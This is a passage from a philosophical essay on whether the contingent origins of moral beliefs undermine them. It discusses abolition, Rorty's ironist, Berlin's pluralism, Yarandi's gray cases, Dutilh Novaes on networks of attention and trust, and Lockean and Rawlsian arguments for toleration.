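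Williams doubted that liberal values have such a history. For liberals to have won the argument against defenders of old Europe's hierarchical societies, both sides would have had to share some aim, such as a certain kind of freedom, that liberalism served better. He saw little reason to think they did, at least until late in the process. As liberalism prevailed, people's ideas about what counts as a good political argument changed along with it. Williams thought liberals could not claim that history had proved them right, though he did not conclude that they should give up their values.

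Opponents of slavery may have a better claim to a vindicatory history than liberals in general. Williams himself argued that most ancient Greeks saw slavery as necessary and did not worry much about whether it was just. They knew that becoming a slave was a disaster for the slave. Someone who defends a disaster as necessary has reason to change his mind if he learns that a society can do without it. This part of the history could therefore vindicate slavery's opponents even by an ancient slaveholder's standards. The rest may not, because a defence of slavery based on race or a God-given order does not depend on necessity.

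The campaign also succeeded for reasons that had little to do with its arguments. Britain's new manufacturing towns were full of people who had no money in sugar and resented the old elite. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the movement to conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Many civilisations had slaves, and people in some of them questioned the practice, but Brown told 80,000 Hours that he thinks only one lasting campaign to abolish it ever began. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent campaigns.

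Brown's evidence shows that abolition could easily not have happened when it did. This is equally unsurprising whether slavery was wrong and profit usually stopped people from saying so, or there was no moral truth to discover and British opinion drifted. So the accidents behind the movement don't favour either view. Sally Haslanger (2023) likewise argues that values can be objective even if people came to hold them through a history that might have gone differently.

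A more serious objection is that we call the change a correction only because we hold the later values. If slavery had survived, its textbooks might describe abolitionism as a passing craze among the ignorant. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid this problem by judging how a society changes instead of what it comes to believe. According to Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, she thinks a society progresses when it learns from its experience and regresses when it shuts that experience out. But an opponent can ask who decides what counts as learning.

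A person can accept some of the claims behind Anderson's test without opposing slavery. A slaveholder could agree that money sways people's judgement, since he would say the same of a rival merchant. He could also find out how many slaves run away and how many free workers ask for masters. The hypothetical textbooks would still have to explain those figures.

Anderson holds a form of contractualism, on which the right principles are those that everyone could will together. Someone who thinks that nature ranks human beings will reject this starting point, so he need not accept that the slaves' refusal matters. But slaveholders who insisted that their slaves were content had already treated the slaves' own view of their lives as relevant. The argument is not circular against them, because it uses a premise they themselves relied on.

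The comparison with medical trials is imperfect for a related reason. Researchers can compare the results of trials of the same drug with and without blinding. Nobody can measure the effect of contention this way, because moral judgements, like upbringings, have no agreed error rate. Anderson has to rely instead on a presumption, like McGrath's, against people with money at stake.

### Newton and other converts

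Someone who changes sides seems able to answer the charge that she believes what she does only because of her upbringing. John Newton could give this answer. He went to sea young, joined the slave trade at nineteen and later commanded slave ships. Rouse notes in *John Newton (1725–1807)* that he left the trade more than thirty years before the abolition committee was founded. He did not publish a pamphlet against the trade until 1788.

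DiPaolo (2020), in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, calls this the conversion defence. DiPaolo thinks it works for a certain kind of convert, who believes the opposite of what she learned as a child, if the critic is complaining only about where her belief came from. But people who say "You just believe that because you were raised to" are often complaining that the believer isn't open to the possibility that she is wrong. A convert can also be closed-minded in this way, and her conversion may make her more so.

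DiPaolo's explanation draws on research into *moral self-licensing*, in which people who have just shown themselves to be decent sometimes feel freer to behave badly. In a 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had first had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Similarly, a convert who has been through a difficult change of mind may feel she has proved that she is open-minded, and so stop listening. DiPaolo's *I'm, like, a very smart person* (2021) uses the same idea to explain why people pronounce on subjects outside their expertise or refuse to guard against their own biases.

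This argument by analogy does not show how many converts behave this way, but it does give a reason not to settle a dispute by counting converts. A convert has also had a second set of influences. By 1788 Newton was a clergyman among evangelicals who opposed the slave trade, and a critic could say that he had merely exchanged the opinions of sailors for those of his new friends.

Newton's change of mind may therefore be less useful as evidence than what he had seen. He could describe the inside of a slave ship, which most members of Parliament could not. He also no longer earned his living from the trade, whereas Whitefield came to support slavery in Georgia when he had something to gain from it. This difference gives us more reason to trust Newton, even if both men were equally sure of themselves afterwards.

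### Other uses for a history of values

Histories of moral beliefs can show more than whether the beliefs are true, false or unjustified. Srinivasan suggests asking what our beliefs and concepts *do*, and she reads Friedrich Nietzsche and the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon partly in this way. For example, Wilberforce's belief that slaves were not yet fit for freedom gave people a reason to keep them in slavery, where they had little schooling and no practice in running their own affairs. These disadvantages then seemed to confirm the belief. Someone who notices this can see how the belief helped to sustain itself, and that giving slaves the freedom they supposedly couldn't use was a way to weaken it.

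In *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, Prescott-Couch (2023) makes a similar case about Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality*. In Nietzsche's story, priests who resented their masters invented an egalitarian "slave morality", which condemned as evil what the masters had called good. Some readers think Nietzsche wanted to show that there are no moral facts, because his history explains moral beliefs without them. Others think he wanted to show that slave morality is unjustified, because resentment is a poor guide to the truth. Prescott-Couch argues that these readings are incompatible, because if there are no moral facts, resentment can't have led anyone away from them.

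The first reading also fails to explain why Nietzsche criticised slave morality in particular. The masters thought their own superiority was an objective fact, so an argument against moral facts would count equally against them. Prescott-Couch thinks Nietzsche objected to the character slave morality expresses and the harm it does, and that a history of a value can help people assess it in these respects whether or not they think anyone was mistaken.

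The same can be done with antislavery. For decades after abolition the British navy hunted slave ships, and later in the nineteenth century British officials cited the fight against slavery as a reason to conquer parts of Africa. A critic can believe that slavery is wrong and still conclude that this belief helped Britons think well of an empire that was taking other people's land.

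## The ironist: what acknowledging the symmetry changes

John Newton could say that he had once been on the other side. Most people have never changed sides on anything so serious, but they can admit that a different life might have put them there. The American philosopher Richard Rorty called someone who always keeps this admission in mind an *ironist*.

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty says that everyone has a *final vocabulary*, the words in which they justify what they do and tell the story of their lives. It may include general words such as "good" and more local ones such as "England" or "the Revolution". The vocabulary is final because people who have to defend it can only argue in a circle. An ironist meets three conditions:

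1. She has radical and continuing doubts about her final vocabulary, because other people's vocabularies, which she has met in person or in books, have impressed her.
2. She realises that no argument phrased in her present vocabulary can remove these doubts.
3. When she philosophises about her situation, she does not think that her vocabulary is closer to reality than others.

A realist could accept the first two conditions. She might think that one vocabulary fits the moral facts best and have no idea whether it is hers. The ironist, who also meets the third condition, gives up that thought. In his London Review of Books essay *The Contingency of Community*, Rorty denies that she therefore considers all outlooks equally correct. He argues that nobody can rise above her own language and institutions and see them as "on a par with all the others". Calling two outlooks equal would require the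 same neutral standpoint as ranking them.

Like Sammy in the library, the ironist worries about what she hasn't read. But she reads to get to know other vocabularies and perhaps make a better one for herself, and she doesn't expect to find a book that settles the matter.

### Opposing cruelty without a proof

Rorty's favourite ironist is also a liberal, which he defines, following the political theorist Judith Shklar, as someone who thinks that cruelty is the worst thing people do. If someone asks this ironist why she shouldn't be cruel, she has no answer that isn't circular. Rorty thinks she can oppose cruelty anyway, because people can be willing to die for a belief while knowing that they owe it to historical accident.

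The ironist's opposition to cruelty does not come from her doubts, though. Rorty called Michel Foucault an ironist unwilling to be a liberal, and Jürgen Habermas a liberal unwilling to be an ironist. He also admitted that irony can be cruel, since one way to humiliate people is to make the things they care about most look obsolete. He wanted ironists to keep their irony mostly private.

Rorty's London Review of Books essay raises a harder problem, because it says that what counts as cruelty depends on the language people speak. He thinks our ancestors could be blind to the cruelty of their own practices because they spoke a language built around those practices. On this view, a planter who calls whipping "discipline" hasn't overlooked a fact. A liberal ironist can offer him new descriptions, perhaps in a slave's memoir, and hope that they move him. But the steady escapes gave abolitionists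 something better than a new description, because they contradicted the planters' own claim that slaves were content.

*Richard Rorty and the Demands of Liberalism* argues that Rorty's ideal is more demanding, because he expects citizens to take an active interest in one another's lives, especially in experiences of cruelty and humiliation. Curious citizens would probably notice more suffering, but they must already care about it, since a torturer may be curious too.

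Conant's *Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth* sets Rorty against George Orwell. Rorty calls sophisticated debate about objective truth "pretty harmless stuff", while Orwell says that the fading of the idea of objective truth frightens him "much more than bombs". In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the torturer O'Brien forces Winston Smith to believe that two and two make five. Rorty thought that free institutions, not a theory of truth, protect people from O'Brien. He is probably right that no theory would have helped Winston. But people want a free press partly so that they can find out what really happened. If, as Rorty proposes, a liberal society simply calls "true" whatever free discussion ends in, it is hard to see how people could ever find out that such a discussion had got something wrong.

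### Does the admission favour anyone?

Some people cannot consistently keep their outlook once they admit that a different upbringing would have given them different values. Suppose a count believes that his family should rule because noble blood gives people a sense of honour that commoners cannot acquire. The village schoolteacher thinks that children learn honour from the people around them. Then the count discovers that a nurse swapped him at birth with the miller's son. His sense of honour has not changed, so commoners evidently can acquire one, and he has lost his argument for noble rule. The schoolteacher can admit, without contradicting her view, that she too learned her values from whoever happened to be around. Even someone with no opinion about aristocracy could see that the admission undermines the count's view but not hers.

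Any outlook that predicts every honest person will come to share it faces a similar difficulty, because its followers must explain why honest people from other homes don't. But the count has to give up only a claim about blood. He could still defend aristocracy on other grounds, such as that villages are more peaceful when one family rules, while admitting that a miller's son would have been taught otherwise.

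The admission may also help indirectly, by leading someone to look for her own mistakes. Suppose an uncle leaves money to Mira and Tom on condition that they agree how to spend it. Mira wants to pay a cousin's university fees, because she thinks people owe more to relatives than to strangers. Tom thinks people owe everyone the same, and he wants to buy malaria nets for children abroad. Each learned their view at home. Suppose also that exactly one of them is right, and that a bystander initially thinks each is equally likely to be.

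Mira admits that she would have agreed with Tom if she had grown up in his home, so she looks hard for flaws in her view. Suppose that a search like hers exposes a wrong view half the time and never overturns a right one. Her view survives. The bystander's confidence in it should now be

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

Then Tom makes the same admission, carries out an equally good search, and keeps his view as well. If Mira is right, the chance that both views would survive is 1 × 0.5, and if Tom is right, it is 0.5 × 1. The bystander's confidence in Mira's view should return to

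0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

So Mira's advantage came from her search, not from the admission, and it lasts only until Tom does what she did. If she had said "Of course, I could have been you" and changed nothing, the bystander would have had no reason to favour her. Even a long search counts for little if she tests her view only by standards she learned at home, since her view might survive whether or not it was right.

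The admission affects how the two can treat each other. Mira can still think Tom is wrong, but she can hardly blame his view on stupidity or a cold heart after saying that she would have held it in his place.

### Schumpeter's civilised man

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that a civilised man differs from a barbarian in realising the "relative validity" of his convictions and yet standing for them "unflinchingly". Isaiah Berlin quoted the remark at the end of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin held that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that people must sometimes choose between them without a common scale. He added that people may have a deep need for a firmer guarantee of their values, but that letting this need govern their conduct is politically immature.

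Michael Sandel, a critic of liberalism, replied, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" He could not see how Berlin could defend a society that puts liberty first if liberty is just one value among many. Many liberal theorists have shared this worry. A common response is to read Berlin's pluralism as "limited", so that it can still serve as a moral foundation for liberalism. *From Pluralism to Liberalism* (2010) challenges that reading.

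Rorty defends Berlin by asking what "relatively valid" means. If it means that people can justify a conviction only to those who already share some of their other beliefs, then every conviction is relatively valid except platitudes and truths of logic or mathematics, which nobody needs courage to stand by. If it means that a conviction would fail to persuade even people whose reason was free of prejudice and passion, then the phrase makes sense only if everyone has a pure faculty of reason under their passions, which Rorty denies. He therefore rejects Sandel's question. In his view, we should no more ask people how they know that freedom is the chief goal of society than how they know that Jones is worthy of their friendship.

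The comparison with friendship is not very reassuring. People sometimes discover that a friend was using them, and then say they were wrong about him. And someone who chooses Jones as a friend doesn't impose that choice on anyone else, whereas a society that puts freedom first imposes its laws on people who would rather it put God or equality first. They can reasonably ask for more justification than a person needs for liking Jones.

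A more ordinary answer to Sandel's question is that someone can act firmly on a belief she is not certain of. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that she ought to hide a refugee from the police. She must still either hide him or not. Once she has decided to hide him, it would be dangerous to waver when the police are at the door, so she has a reason to stand firm even without certainty. Her doubt can show in other ways, such as a willingness to listen to a friend who thinks she is making a mistake.

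This explains how a person can be both doubtful and resolute, but it doesn't help them decide what to be resolute about. Someone could fit Schumpeter's description of a civilised man and still stand unflinchingly for something vile.

### Small worries and what to do about them

The woman with the refugee has to act at once, but people with more time can investigate. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief can give someone a reason to inquire even when it doesn't give them sufficient reason to drop the belief.

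He distinguishes three kinds of case. In a *doomed* case, a person learns enough that he must give up the belief, as when he discovers that a skilled hypnotist biased him towards A. J. Ayer's arguments for emotivism, an early form of expressivism. In an *innocuous* case, the influence is nothing to worry about. A father's promise of an expensive toy may be the only reason a boy learned that vinegar turns litmus paper red, but it gives the boy no reason to doubt what he saw. In a *gray* case, the influence is worrying but does not clearly defeat the belief.

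Yarandi's main gray case concerns Silvia, a historian of medicine whose father was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. Her friend Sarah, who hasn't read the documents, suggests that Silvia's upbringing left her with an unconscious sympathy for communists. Yarandi thinks Silvia may keep her conclusion, but that Sarah's suggestion gives her a reason to check it, one that makes checking advisable but not required.

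To show that there are such reasons, he imagines another historian, who has spent two months studying documents in a library. She hears that somebody replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. The chance that it was hers is tiny, so she need not give up her findings, but it would be sensible to phone the library. Calling would give people reason to trust her more in future, though Yarandi thinks they would have no reason to trust her less if she didn't call because she had lost interest in the subject. In the story she does call, and her case changes from gray to doomed when she learns that forgeries had replaced more than nine tenths of the library's historical documents six months before she began.

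Silvia could try to make her own case clear by finding out more about the influence of her upbringing, perhaps with psychological tests for bias. Yarandi admits this may not work, since it is hard to measure how an upbringing affected one person's judgement. Silvia could also look for more evidence about the plague. Yarandi gives the example of an astronomer who first rejected the idea that the sun orbits the earth partly out of hostility to his abusive father, who believed it. By the time the astronomer has a doctorate, his evidence is so strong that his feelings about his father hardly matter. Or Silvia could show the documents to people with a different upbringing and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

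Jane's and Eric's views about meat look like gray cases. They could both study what cattle feel, though they won't find out from any archive how much it matters. The last remedy may help them more than it first seems, because Yarandi's "neutral" person need only be free of the *same* influence. Nobody's view of animals is untouched by upbringing, but a woman from a fishing port was raised by neither Jains nor ranchers. If Jane's arguments persuade people from many kinds of homes, it becomes less likely that they persuade her only because of her own. The same would be true of Eric's, so both sets of arguments would have to be tried on such people to learn the result.

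Merely recommending inquiry seems too weak when a belief affects other people. Yarandi allows that some jobs, such as a researcher's, may require more. Eric can let the worry go if all he has is an opinion, but a minister drafting a law on slaughterhouses ought to look into it.

### Attention and trust

Mill advised the churchman to seek out objections, but the churchman may not know anyone who would raise them, or may not trust the people who do. Catarina Dutilh Novaes's model of how people exchange beliefs and arguments takes this into account. First, a person can consider only what reaches her through her *network of attention*, the people and media she notices. Next, she chooses among these sources according to how reliable and trustworthy they seem to her. She engages with what a source says only after she has chosen it. In *Can Arguments Change Minds?*, Dutilh Novaes points out that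 a good deal of evidence suggests arguments are not very efficient at changing minds. On her model, an argument can fail before anyone has assessed it. In a draft of the paper, Dutilh Novaes (2023) discusses two people who did change their minds partly because of arguments, but only in favourable social conditions.

Megan Phelps-Roper's story shows how this can happen. She grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which her grandfather had founded and which picketed funerals with signs about God's hatred of gay people. She ran the church's Twitter account, where she and a Jewish blogger, David Abitbol, argued and mocked each other before becoming friendly. He pointed out that the church preached repentance, but one of its signs called for the death penalty for gay people, which would take away any chance to repent. She had heard plenty of criticism before, but this came from someone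 she had begun to respect and was based on premises she accepted. She left the church in 2012.

Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *Should We Be Genealogically Anxious?*, accepts that who catches our attention is largely beyond our control, but thinks we can partly rewire our networks of attention and trust. She concludes that worrying about the origins of our beliefs may increase our control over them, if it encourages a critical attitude towards the surroundings that produced them.

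People can also change their sources for the worse. A bored teenager who decides that his teachers have fed him liberal opinions may start following racists online, and he too will feel that he is thinking for himself. Both he and Phelps-Roper took charge of their sources. The difference between them may be that Abitbol showed her a contradiction she could check for herself, while the teenager has only swapped one set of sources for another.

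### From symmetry to restraint

If two people still disagree, they may have to decide whether one of them can use the law against the other. John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), imagined two Christian churches in Constantinople, one Arminian and one Calvinist, and asked which had the right to take away the other's property and freedom. He argued that orthodoxy could not decide this, because every church is "orthodox to itself" and no judge on earth can settle the dispute between them.

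John Rawls gave the modern version of this argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked why reasonable people in a free society go on disagreeing about religion and morality, and answered by listing what he called the *burdens of judgement*. The evidence is complex, people give the same considerations different weight, and moral concepts are vague in hard cases. He also included the effect of a person's whole course of life on how she assesses evidence and values, which brings Cohen's problem into politics. His argument for restraint runs roughly as follows:

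1. Laws force people to do things, and in a democracy the power behind them belongs to all citizens as equals.
2. Because of the burdens of judgement, reasonable citizens will hold opposed outlooks.
3. A citizen who wants the state to enforce her whole outlook will say that it is true, not merely that it is hers. Every other citizen can say the same, and none can prove it to the rest.
4. It is therefore unreasonable for any of them to use state power to suppress the others' reasonable outlooks. On fundamental questions, they should justify laws by reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept.

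This argument addresses what Ann may impose on Beth, which Sher's practical reply left open. Rawls does not ask either friend to doubt her view, though Brian Barry thought he should have. If someone is certain that heretics go to hell, disagreement among reasonable people is a poor reason to let heretics go there. Barry argued that restraint makes sense only if nobody can be certain enough of such views to justify imposing them. Rawls relies instead on fairness, the idea that equal citizens owe one another terms they could all accept. A believer who puts salvation above fairness can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

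Restraint is also less even-handed when the dispute is about what people may do to a third party. In Constantinople, each church can leave the other alone. But if the law leaves abortion to each woman's conscience, Ann gets the law she wants, while Beth thinks it permits killing. If the law leaves eating meat to each person's conscience, Eric gets the law he wants, and cattle are still killed. Sandel made this objection to Rawls using the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no side on slavery, because Americans disagreed about it. Lincoln answered that this was sensible only for someone who didn't think slavery was wrong.

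Rawls can reply that slavery violates the equality his argument depends on. That is a good reply for anyone who counts slaves as equals, but Douglas said that white men had made the government for white men. Rawls's reasoning also leaves open whether a fetus counts. He once suggested in a footnote that any reasonable balance of public values would give women a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. He later explained that he had meant this as an opinion, not an argument.

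### Is toleration one of the contested values?

Some people conclude directly from "neither of us can show that we are right" that "we should leave each other alone". Bernard Williams thought a popular kind of relativism made a similar mistake. Its adherents hold that right and wrong are relative to a society, but also that it would be wrong for one society to interfere with another, as if *that* judgement were not relative to anything. Benito Mussolini drew the opposite conclusion in a 1921 newspaper article. He argued that if all ideologies are equally fictions, anyone may create his own and impose it with all the energy he has. His argument is no less logical than the tolerant relativist's, because both need a further premise about how to treat people, and the two supplied different ones.

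The admission does support a narrower toleration among people who want to be right. If Jane thinks she may have missed something, she has a reason to keep it legal for Eric to tell her so, and he has the same reason to let her speak. This protects argument but not the farm, and it doesn't apply to Mussolini, who didn't want to be corrected.

Toleration may therefore have to be one of the values that people stand for. Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether humans may shape the values of AI systems and of later generations, counts pluralism and tolerance among "our own values", though he doubts that this is enough to answer people who object to such control. The lack of neutral support doesn't trouble David Enoch, who tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that liberals don't lose confidence in their basic principles "at the first sight of disagreement".

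A liberal who takes this line can still offer her opponents more than a restatement of her own view. Locke's question about Constantinople works on anyone who would object if the other church took power and treated him as he proposes to treat its members. Most people would object, so they have their own reason to want a rule that protects both sides. R. M. Hare described someone it would not persuade, a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare called such people fanatics and thought there were very few of them.
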